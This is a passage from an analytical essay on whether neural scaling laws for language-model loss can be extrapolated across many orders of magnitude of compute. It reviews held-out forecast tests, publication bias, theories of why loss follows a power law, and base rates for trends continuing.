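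The broken power law's forecast could not have failed in the way OpenAI's could, because the answer was already in the plot. OpenAI's formula has three adjustable constants, while the broken power law has at least six if it includes a break. With a single held-out point, a good match can't show that the extra constants describe anything real. The extrapolation distance is also uncertain. OpenAI says only that its small runs used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, so the additional factor of ten depends on the points in the plot and on which of them were used in the fit.

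The same paper reports that some of its forecasts for image classification and language tasks missed badly. On one image task, the broken power law had a typical error of about 24 percent, compared with 13 percent for a plain power law. Caballero and colleagues think that in these cases the largest fitted point lay near or before a break, and there were too few points to distinguish the break from noise.

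The next table collects the tests, including one from the previous section on rewritten training text.

| Test | Quantity | Extrapolation factor | Error | Forecast fixed before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Loss on internal code | At least 10,000 | "High accuracy", no figure | Fixed shortly after the start |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Benchmark scores | About 10,000 | Slight underestimate | Not stated |
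| Marin, Delphi | Loss | 300 | Within 0.2% | Yes |
| Liang, mixture of experts | Loss | Not stated | Loss below the forecast | Yes |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss on particle data | 5 to 113 | Mean 0.26%, maximum 0.66% | Yes |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss with rewritten text | About 33 | Within 1.1% | The fit determined the data mixture |
| *Predictable Scale* | Loss | More than 10 | Mean 0.50% | Not stated |
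| *Skaling*, 112 runs | Loss | Within one collection | 0.60%; additive formula 2.34% | No |
| *Skaling*, three distant runs | Loss | About 10 | 0.70%; additive formula 5.17% | No |
| *InfoLaw* | Loss | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Mean 0.15%, maximum 0.96% | Not stated |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | Benchmark accuracy | Up to 6.7 | Mean below 3 points | No |
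| Caballero and colleagues | GPT-4's loss on code | More than 100,000 | No figure | No |

### What one percent of the loss is worth

All the percentage errors for loss in the table are fractions of the total loss, most of which is usually the floor. To see what an error means for scaling, it has to be compared with the reducible loss instead. If a forecast is off by a fraction ε of the total loss L, its error as a fraction of the reducible loss is

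ε·L/(L − E).

The reducible part of the loss shrinks as compute grows, so the same percentage error in total loss becomes more serious. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted curve gives a loss of 1.91 nats, of which 0.095 is reducible. A one percent error in the total is 0.019 nats, or a fifth of the reducible part.

An error in predicted loss can also be expressed as a difference in compute. If a model's loss is 1 percent higher than the curve predicts (ε = 0.01), the model performs as the curve predicts for a smaller compute budget. The ratio of the actual budget to the smaller one is (1 + ε·L/(L − E))^(1/γ), where L is the predicted loss, E is the irreducible loss, and γ ≈ 0.178 is the exponent on compute.

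| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | 1% of total loss (nats) | Share of reducible loss | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.488 | 0.023 | 5% | 1.3-fold |
| 10²³ | 0.215 | 0.020 | 9% | 1.7-fold |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 0.019 | 20% | 2.8-fold |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 0.019 | 45% | 8-fold |
| 10²⁹ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 100% | 49-fold |
| 2.8 × 10³² | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 410% | 9,000-fold |

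The last row is the worked example of the Direct Approach. At about 10²⁹ FLOP, a loss 1 percent below the prediction would equal the fitted irreducible loss, so errors in that direction are not meaningful beyond that point.

At today's scales, the refitted curve falls from 1.91 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.88 at 10²⁶. A prediction of no improvement from ten times the compute would therefore be wrong by only 1.7 percent. A useful scaling law has to be much more accurate than that, so an error of 1 percent is hardly a success.

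Marin's result passes this test. Delphi's text and tokenizer differ from Hoffmann's, but on the refitted curve an error of 0.2 percent at 10²³ FLOP would be 0.004 nats, or 2 percent of the reducible loss. Changing the compute by only about 11 percent would change the loss by the same amount. Tests this precise can also rule out some rival curves. For example, the two formulas compared earlier, one with a floor and the other with a slow second power law instead, agree closely up to 10²² FLOP but differ by 1.5 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP.

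To get the Direct Approach's compute requirement right to within a factor of two, a forecast would have to predict the loss at the target to within about 0.0006 nats, or 0.03 percent of the total loss. It would have to be about six times as precise as Marin's forecast, at a compute budget billions of times larger.

### Which forecasts reach print

A developer whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it, and a company may see the failure as a trade secret. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, but they could make published forecasts look more accurate than forecasts in general. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percent, and teams published only forecasts that missed by less than 1 percent, 62 percent of forecasts would go unpublished. Published forecasts would miss by about 0.5 percent on average, much like the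 values in the table, while the average for all forecasts would be 1.6 percent.

Publishing the forecast first prevents this, provided that the result is published whether or not the forecast was right. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions before large training runs and hoped that others would too. It also reported that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems in a coding test. Marin's two forecasts follow this practice. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* found no earlier scaling study that had committed to a prediction and then trained the large models.

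Some failures become known because a later team corrects them, as Hoffmann's team did with Kaplan's formula for the best model size. A survey that Lourie and colleagues cite found that many published laws were hard to reproduce and that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

Choosing among formulas brings a similar bias. In *Predictable Scale*, the Farseer law beats Hoffmann's formula. In *Skaling*, the paper's own formula beats both, partly on the same runs. Caballero and colleagues likewise find that their own formulas are the most accurate on most tasks. These results may all be correct, but researchers seldom propose a formula that predicts worse than existing ones. They can also keep revising a formula until it does well on the hidden runs, which effectively makes those runs part of the fit.

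Selection can also occur inside a ladder. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, studied more than 6,000 training runs of models that make predictions from tables of data. At each compute budget, they picked the best configuration using a few evaluation datasets, then scored it on one they had left out. The chosen configurations looked better than they were, even when the scaling law fitted them closely. Shrinking this bias to the size of the fitting error took 8 datasets for one measure of accuracy and 20 for another.

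Choosing the configuration with the lowest measured loss tends to underestimate its true loss, because the best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one. If ten configurations are equally good and each measured loss has random noise of 0.5 percent, the lowest will be about 0.8 percent too low on average. This would do little harm if it happened equally at every scale, but developers may try hundreds of configurations on a small model and only one on the largest. The small models then look too good, and the fitted curve is too flat. Poor tuning of small models has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

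### Recipes built to stay on the curve

These forecasts are accurate partly because developers engineer training to be predictable. OpenAI states that a large focus of the GPT-4 project was building training methods that scale predictably, because extensive tuning at full size was impractical. It used the forecast to increase its confidence in the final run. If a large run departs from the expected curve, developers have good reason to suspect a fault, such as a bad learning rate, and to fix it. The published loss then comes from the corrected training setup.

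Lourie and colleagues found that the training recipe can greatly affect how well a scaling law predicts the performance of larger models. Tuning the training options separately for each combination of model size and amount of data halved the squared error of their forecast for the largest models, and lowering the learning rate during each run cut it by 98 percent. A team that stopped before that last step might have concluded that the law failed.

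The successes are still real. A forecaster predicting the loss of next year's model can reasonably assume that skilled engineers will be working on it. Extrapolating over ten orders of magnitude requires the much stronger assumption that each time a training recipe stops working, someone will find a replacement that returns the loss to the old curve. A curve fitted to small models provides no evidence about whether that will happen.

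### The current frontier

The largest models offer surprisingly little help in testing these predictions. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes members of its team saying that the internal codebase is still their best held-out test, so the company continued to track the quantity it had forecast for GPT-4. The team members also say that, by convention, each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase in compute.

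GPT-5 broke with that convention by using less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training, the further training that follows next-token prediction. A company can make that shift because loss no longer follows the scaling curve, or because it still does but another method gives more improvement for the money, so the shift is not evidence that GPT-4.5 missed its predicted loss. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale post-training.

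Delphi is the test with the clearest published prediction error, but its largest run used only 10²³ FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

### From the longest test to the target

The longest forecast made before its result was known is OpenAI's, which extrapolated across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The longest with a published error in the loss is Marin's, at 2.5 orders of magnitude. The worked example is 11 orders of magnitude beyond the largest of Hoffmann's fixed compute budgets with the refitted constants, and 13.3 with the original ones. With the refitted exponent, using ten thousand times the compute reduces the reducible loss to about a fifth, but the worked example requires reducing it to about a ninetieth.

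Even a very accurate short-range forecast does not show that the long-range forecast is right, because a single error can have different causes. Suppose that Delphi's loss had been 0.2 percent above its forecast and that the refitted curve applied to it. If the only cause were a slightly wrong exponent, the forecast error would grow steadily with distance, and the compute requirement at the target would still be right to within a factor of two. But if the extra 0.004 nats were a part of the model's error that does not shrink with scale, they would take up nine tenths of the 0.0045 nats that the target allows, and the compute requirement would be several hundred thousand times higher. One result at one scale cannot distinguish these cases, but a series of forecasts at increasing distances could, if the errors were small enough to show a trend.

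Developers cannot yet test the target itself. Even if one could afford a scaling ladder whose largest run matched Grok 4, a forecast 10,000 times beyond that run would reach only 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 1/56 of the compute the worked example requires with the refitted constants, and less than 1/10,000 of what it requires with Hoffmann's.

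## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Nobody can yet test the curve near the target scale, so further confidence in it has to come from understanding what produces it. If a theory derived the power law from properties of text or of networks, researchers would know which properties must persist for the law to hold and could check them directly. Several mechanisms can produce a power law, and the scale at which the law breaks down depends on which one is responsible.

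### The dimension of the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. The number of independent directions on the surface is its intrinsic dimension, d. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller cells and make a simple prediction in each.

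Suppose that N parameters give N cells. Each cell then has a side of length s ∝ N^(−1/d). Within a cell, a linear approximation to a smooth function misses by an amount proportional to s², and the KL divergence grows as the square of a small error in the probabilities. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to s⁴:

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d).

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also about 4/d.

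This theory can explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of scale. Halving the side of the cells in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so if d is large, increasing the parameters by many orders of magnitude makes the cells only modestly smaller. Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training small networks to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α, where α is the size exponent.

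For language, the dimension implied by the exponent does not match the measured one. Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a GPT-type model. The theory permits this, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent if the function has simplifying structure. However, 0.076 came from a fit without a loss floor. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a size exponent of 0.348, which implies a dimension of 11.5, much further from the measured value. A dimension of 90 guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044, which is too weak a bound for forecasting. Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the theory applies to text, since sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold.

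Sharma and Kaplan expect the power law to end when a model overfits its data or the loss reaches the entropy. They also suggest the manifold could be shaped like a pancake, with some directions so thin that only very large models can resolve them. Suppose it has 12 wide directions and 12 that are a tenth as wide. The size exponent is then 4/12, or 0.33, until the cells are as narrow as the thin directions, at about 10¹² cells. Beyond that, the model has to divide all 24 directions, and the exponent drops to 0.17.

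Bahri and colleagues identify another change of slope, which occurs when the dataset stays fixed while the network grows very wide. The gap between the loss and its limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the dimension of the data. Their derivations hold either dataset size or network size fixed, or treat it as unlimited. Compute-optimal training increases both together, so neither exponent strictly applies to it.

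### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn discrete facts and skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and learn the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th skill helps to predict a fraction p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)) of tokens, a form of Zipf's law. If learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the skill applies, a model with the first n skills has

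L − E ∝ Σ_{k>n} p_k ∝ n^(−α).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the parameter count, N, and the size exponent is α. Learning a skill from data requires a minimum number of examples. The rarest skill the model can learn from D tokens is the one for which D·p_n equals that minimum, so n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)) and the data exponent is α/(1+α).

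Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, yet the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that affected its parameters in similar ways. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill. On a log-log plot, group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24. The slope implied by α, the exponent relating the Pythia models' loss to their size, was −1.08, though α would nearly double if the fit allowed for irreducible loss. But the measured slope is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it is consistent with any α from 0.04 to 0.44. Ten times the parameters would remove 9 percent of the reducible loss at the low end of that range and 64 percent at the high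 end. For most tokens, the loss also improved at several model sizes instead of just one. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

The theory also gets the data exponent wrong. With α = 0.348 it predicts 0.258, but the refit gives 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps too. Its alternative, the Domino model, makes the size and training exponents equal. This is closer to the refit, but the paper does not claim that the model fully describes scaling. The theories disagree about whether the size or data exponent is larger. Majumdar derives both from the correlations between tokens across a mixture of tasks, and finds that the data exponent is larger, provided that a factor for architectural overhead is at least 1.

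Zhao and Ren assume that a skill's frequency falls with its rank r as r^(−z) and its effect on the loss falls as r^(−w), which gives a data exponent of (w−1)/z. If w−1 is also the size exponent, the refit implies that z is about 0.95. Frequencies that fall this slowly can't sum to one over an infinite list of skills, so Zipf's law would have to stop at some rank. The data and size exponents are uncertain enough that z could be slightly above 1, but the case where the law stops is still worth working out.

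### If Zipf's law stops at some rank

Suppose that Zipf's law holds down to the last skill that a model with 10¹² parameters can learn, and that there are no rarer skills. The unlearned part of the list now has an end, so the size penalty becomes

A·(N^(−α) − (10¹²)^(−α)).

The table evaluates this with the refit's A and α, assuming plentiful data.

| Parameters | Penalty, endless list (nats) | Penalty, list that ends (nats) | Local exponent, list that ends |
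|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.796 | 0.763 | 0.36 |
| 10⁹ | 0.357 | 0.325 | 0.38 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.44 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.63 |
| 10¹² | 0.032 | 0 | |
| 10¹³ | 0.015 | 0 | |

On a log-log plot of the true reducible loss, the curve steepens noticeably about two orders of magnitude before the loss stops falling at 10¹² parameters. Researchers couldn't make this plot, because they don't know the true floor. The two penalties differ by a constant 0.032 nats at every size up to 10¹² parameters, so a fit with an adjustable floor would describe all the smaller models perfectly. It would give the usual exponent of 0.348 and a floor that is 0.032 nats too low. The total loss would follow this fitted curve up to 10¹² parameters and then abruptly stop falling.

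A forecast from that fit would be too pessimistic. Under the refit, the Direct Approach's worked example requires a model with about 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters, but here 10¹² would be enough.

Now suppose that the list continues past this point, but with α halved, so that frequencies fall more slowly. The remaining skills account for 0.065 nats instead of 0.032. The smaller models' losses again fit the original power law perfectly, this time with a floor 0.032 nats too high. Beyond 10¹² parameters the exponent is 0.174. Reducing the size penalty to its level in the worked example takes about 2 × 10²⁰ parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the refit implies.

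In this theory, skills that none of the measured models has learned add the same total to each model's loss. The fitted loss floor includes that total, so the measured losses give no information about how the frequencies of those skills fall.

When data is the limiting factor, the corner in the loss curve is rounded because some rare skills appear in the data early by chance. Zhao and Ren show that if the list of skills is finite, the remaining loss eventually decays exponentially.

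Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a similar result about repeated attempts at a problem. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems can still follow a power law, but only if enough of them are nearly impossible that the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. Pythia models had such a distribution on 128 mathematics problems. In tests on synthetic data, estimating the exponent from this distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly. Knowing the mechanism can therefore improve a forecast, but this method must still assume the distribution's shape at success rates too low to measure.

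### Overlapping features

A power law can also come from the way a network stores information. A network of width m represents each token or concept, called a feature, as a list of m numbers, or a vector. At most m vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so a network with more features than that has to let them overlap, which researchers call superposition. An active feature then sends a false signal to the features that overlap with it, and the error is proportional to the square of the overlap. The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a typical squared overlap is 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, conclude that

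L − E ∝ 1/m.

In the researchers' toy networks with 10,240 features, the loss exponent was close to 1 even when feature frequencies did not follow a power law. This result requires that frequencies fall with rank no more steeply than a power law with an exponent of about 1.5. Token frequencies meet this condition, with an exponent near 1. When the researchers suppressed superposition, the networks did not represent rare features, and the loss behaved as the skill theory predicts.

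The exponent in width was 0.91 ± 0.04 across four families of public language models. In Hoffmann's models, the number of parameters grew with width m as m^2.52, so the refit's size exponent corresponds to 0.88 ± 0.06 in width. This is the closest any of these theories comes to matching the size exponent.

The size exponent also depends on the shape of the models, because the parameter count is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers. The theory gives an exponent of 1/3 if depth grows in proportion to width, and 1/2 if depth is fixed. If developers only add layers, width stays fixed, so the 1/m term stops falling and looks like part of the floor. Liu and colleagues note that models between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, and they expect a different scaling law there, which they have not derived. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's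 finding that models of equal size but very different shapes have nearly the same loss. Liu and colleagues conjecture that limited depth causes about as much error as limited width in real models.

The number of features is another limit, because only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps this small. At a width of 10,000, that is 50 million vectors, which is ample for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens but perhaps not for every concept and fact. Features beyond that number would overlap more, and their errors might not fall as 1/m.

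### The statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text. One is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows. With n tokens of context, the entropy exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to n^(−g). The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. They take the correlation between tokens n positions apart to fall as n^(−c).

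A model can learn to use a token n places back only if its training data reveal the correlation. Random noise in a correlation estimated from D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2), so the correlation is detectable when n^(−c) exceeds D^(−1/2), up to a constant. The useful context therefore grows as n* ∝ D^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within this range, its reducible loss comes mainly from the context it can't yet use:

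L − E ∝ (n*)^(−g) ∝ D^(−g/(2c)).

The researchers measured c by counting pairs of tokens. They could not count long contexts directly, so they estimated g from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, and found similar values with several architectures.

| Text | g | c | Predicted data exponent | 95% interval fitted to trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.177 to 0.195 (first 5 points); 0.149 to 0.175 (first 12) |
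| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.132 to 0.155 (first 5 points); 0.147 to 0.161 (all 8) |

This result is impressive because nobody adjusted the prediction to fit the loss curves. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling with g and c, and they largely did. For LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, though, the curves lined up best with c near 0.65, which would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25.

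On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail when the useful context approaches the context window, because the model then can't use correlations it could otherwise learn from its data. These fits do not subtract a loss floor, so a nonzero floor could also contribute to the decline, and the exponents are not directly comparable with the refit's 0.366.

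The experiments tested useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. At the measured values of c, growing the useful context from 30 tokens to a full window of 100,000 would take six to seven more orders of magnitude of data. Other changes should come sooner. Most TinyStories texts end within 200 tokens, and the useful context would reach that length with about 30 times as much data. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that. The researchers used only the short-range value, so under their theory the data exponent should change once models use longer contexts.

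The exponent also depends on how quickly a model learns to use the context within its range. If the error from using that context imperfectly falls more slowly than D^(−g/(2c)), it eventually dominates and makes the exponent smaller. In measurements at context lengths of up to 12 tokens, this error fell faster. The theory covers only the case where data limits performance, and it gives no exponent for model size.

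Even within those limits, the predicted exponents are too imprecise for a very long extrapolation. The 7 percent uncertainty in the TinyStories exponent changes the data requirement ten orders of magnitude away by a factor of about five, and the 18 percent uncertainty for WikiText changes it by a factor of about 60.

### Power laws without power-law data

Both the skill theory and Cagnetta's theory trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks on an 8,192-point graph. Neither the graph's connections nor the walks followed a power law, but the loss did, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size.

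To check the shape of the curves, they also fitted exponentials. In most cases, the power law had a mean squared error 5 to 100 times lower than the exponential. The factor was about 7 for model size and 24 for data on the random graph, and about 15 for each with two-layer transformers trained on real text. Power laws therefore fit the random-walk results nearly as well as the language results. Ruling out an exponential is little help in judging extrapolation, however, because the more serious alternatives are curves with a break or a second, slower power law.

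The exponents changed with the complexity of the data. For model size, the average exponent was about 1 for text generated from pairs of adjacent words, 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 for real text. The exponent also depends on how the model learns. On a random walk, counting steps gives a data exponent of 1, better than the transformer's 0.75. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law in model size might disappear if models of every size were trained with the best possible method, since small models often fail because they are hard to train, not because they are too small to represent the answer.

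A clean power law is therefore poor evidence for any particular mechanism. The mechanism matters for forecasts because the power law can stop holding at different scales depending on whether it comes from a list of skills, the width of the network or correlations in the text.

### Ten more orders of magnitude

None of these theories justifies extrapolating a fitted curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. If developers split the compute according to the refit, models grow about 130,000-fold and datasets about 75,000-fold. The table shows how far each mechanism would have to continue unchanged.

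| Theory | What has to stay the same | How far it has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | The number of dimensions | Cells 2.8 times narrower |
| Skills by frequency | Zipf's law | 130,000 times as many skills |
| Superposition | The relation between width and model size, with enough room for all features | Networks about 110 times wider |
| Language statistics | The decay of entropy and correlations | Useful context 400 to 600 times longer |

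The manifold theory offers the best case for a long extrapolation, because ten orders of magnitude more compute would make the cells less than three times narrower. If researchers could show that text has a manifold of about 11.5 dimensions, with no thin directions, it would be reasonable to expect the exponent to persist. But the dimension they measured is at least eight times that, and the theory may not apply to text at all. Cagnetta's theory has the strongest quantitative support for language, but only over short contexts, and at 32 tokens WikiText already departs from the power law the theory requires.

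Even a correct exponent would not be enough to calculate a compute requirement. These theories predict how steeply the loss falls, but researchers still have to estimate the height of the curve and its floor by fitting training runs, and those estimates are uncertain.

Theory may be more useful for predicting where a power law will break, because researchers can measure correlations between distant tokens without training a model. If Cagnetta's theory holds at larger scales, a change in how those correlations decay with distance would show where the data exponent is likely to change.

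## How likely the trend is to persist

No theory yet guarantees that the curve will continue, so forecasters also need more general evidence about how often regularities hold beyond the measured range. Statisticians who study power laws have reason to be wary, but forecasts of technology trends have a better record.

### When to believe a power law

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 data sets that other researchers had suggested follow power laws, including the sizes of cities, wildfires and blackouts. They fitted a power law to each, generated artificial data from the fit, and counted how often the artificial data matched a power law as poorly as the real data did. They rejected the power law if this happened 10 percent of the time or less. They then compared all the power-law fits, including the rejected ones, with rival curves.

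Seventeen data sets passed the first test, but Clauset and colleagues found the power law truly convincing for only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. They could rule out an exponential in all but three cases, but a log-normal in only one. A log-normal looks almost straight on a log-log plot over realistic ranges. They warn that curves that fit the data equally well can lead to very different conclusions beyond its range.

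Their tests apply to distributions, which describe how often each size occurs, so researchers can't use them directly on a curve of loss against compute. Researchers still need to test a scaling law against serious alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues cite this work, but the exponential they tested is one of the easiest alternatives to reject.

By a common rule of thumb, a power law should form a straight line on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Scaling laws easily meet this standard for compute. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, however, reducible loss changes only threefold, or about half an order of magnitude, across Hoffmann's fixed compute budgets. A change of two orders of magnitude in loss would require a compute range of 11 orders of magnitude, which is about the gap between the largest of those budgets and the Direct Approach's worked example.

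A believable power law also needs a mechanism. The law relating an organism's metabolic rate to its body size has a theory behind it and holds from bacteria to whales. Machine-learning scaling laws have several candidate mechanisms, which imply different points at which the trend would end.

### A simple persistence model

The model below is only an illustration, but it shows what someone has to assume to argue from past success. Suppose breaks arrive at random, at a constant rate of λ per order of magnitude of compute. The chance of no break in n orders is then e^(−λn). Nobody knows λ, so start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. After n orders without a break, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density n·e^(−λn), and the chance of no break in the next m orders is

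∫₀^∞ n·e^(−λn)·e^(−λm) dλ = n/(n + m).

If a trend has broken k times over n orders of magnitude, its chance of continuing through the next m orders without another break is (n/(n + m))^(k+1). A trend with no breaks in seven orders has a 0.47 chance of getting through the next eight without one. If it has broken once, the chance is 0.22.

| Extrapolation | Orders observed | Orders ahead | Chance of no break, none so far | Chance of no break, one so far |
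|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more order | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Example in the text | 7 | 8 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Kaplan's range to the worked example, refit | 8 | 11.4 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Hoffmann's budgets to the worked example, refit | 2.7 | 11.0 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Hoffmann's budgets to the worked example, original constants | 2.7 | 13.3 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The prior strongly affects these numbers. A uniform prior gives no weight to a law that never breaks. Suppose instead that the law has an even chance of never breaking, and that otherwise its break rate is uniformly distributed between zero and one per order of magnitude. After seven orders without a break, the chance that the law holds for the next eight rises to 0.93. To justify that prior, a forecaster would need a theory that makes an exact law likely.

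The number of past breaks depends on what qualifies as one. Counting the lump at the bottom of Kaplan's curve gives one, but excluding one-layer networks may leave none. Even a modest change matters, because a 15 percent drop in the exponent halfway to the worked example's target would raise the compute requirement tenfold.

Researchers may also have missed some breaks, since a curve with an adjustable floor can hide a gentle break. If they would notice only half of the breaks that matter, seven orders of magnitude without an apparent break count as only 3.5, and the estimate falls from 0.47 to 0.30. The rate of breaks may not be constant either. Breaks could be common among tiny networks and rare among large ones, or become common when developers run out of training text.

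The estimate also depends on measuring distance in orders of magnitude, which makes sense if each tenfold increase in compute is about as likely to break the trend as the last. Measured in raw FLOP, Hoffmann's largest budget is such a small fraction of the compute required that the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 90 billion. Measured in years, the chance is about 0.4, because Kaplan's team published its law six years ago, in 2020, and at fivefold growth a year, it would take about eight more years to get from Grok 4's compute to the refit's requirement.

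Technology forecasters face a similar choice between a generalized Moore's law, which predicts costs from the passage of time, and Wright's law, which predicts them from cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, the two laws give the same forecast. Likewise, years and orders of magnitude of compute increase together while compute grows steadily, but the two measures start at different points and would diverge if growth slowed.

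### Gott's rule and its critics

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by another route. He assumed that an observer is equally likely to encounter something at any point in its lifetime, and argued that something that has lasted n years therefore has a chance of n/(n + m) of lasting at least m more. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) gives a general version, in which the chance that the remaining lifetime is between a and b times the past one is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). For a scaling law that has held for seven orders of magnitude, this gives an even chance that the next break is between 2.3 and 21 orders away.

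Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's assumption cannot support such forecasts. The assumption implies that a phenomenon of unknown age is as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. Once the observer learns the age, though, the forecast depends entirely on the prior for the total lifetime T, and Gott's rule follows only when that prior is proportional to 1/T². The persistence model uses the same prior, because averaging the lifetime density λ·e^(−λT) over a uniform λ gives 1/T².

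To make the point, Caves offered Gott bets in 1999 on six dogs, each more than ten years old. For each dog, Caves would win $1,000 if it died before reaching twice its current age and pay $2,000 if it did not. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so the bets favored him. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six.

Gott replied that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. His *Space Longevity* reports that the rule's 95 percent intervals were correct for 94.55 percent of the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, with one case still undecided. Like his reply, this result supports the rule for a group selected without regard to age, a use Caves accepts, but not for an individual whose age is known.

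The rule fails for old dogs because dogs have a typical lifespan, and Caves recommends it only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Scaling laws have at least one, because compute-optimal training would run out of human text well before it met the worked example's requirement. Unless developers find an adequate substitute for that text, the persistence model is too optimistic.

By contrast, Monton and Roush (2001) say in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* that Gott wrongly assumes the human race will not last forever. The uniform prior similarly assumes that a scaling law will eventually break, which is why adding a 50% chance that the law never breaks changed the result so much.

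### The record of technology forecasts

A large collection of trends extrapolated in the same way would be a better guide than a single rule. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built one from the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. For each past date, they estimated the rate of improvement from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

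They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year adds a steady improvement and a random shock that does not fade. If K is the typical size of a shock, w the number of yearly changes in the estimate and τ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately

K²·(τ + τ²/w).

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/w term comes from error in the estimated rate of improvement. The second term is larger when the forecast covers a longer period than the data behind it. Real errors grew with the length of the forecast much as this formula predicts, but they were larger because one year's shock tends to resemble the next. Beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Some technologies had clear breaks in their trends, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting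 useless.

This is encouraging because the longest of these forecasts reached four times as far as the data behind them. The worked example extrapolates by about the same ratio, since its target lies 11 orders of magnitude beyond budgets that span 2.7. However, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full histories, including nuclear power and crude oil, so the comparison may be missing some trends that stalled or reversed.

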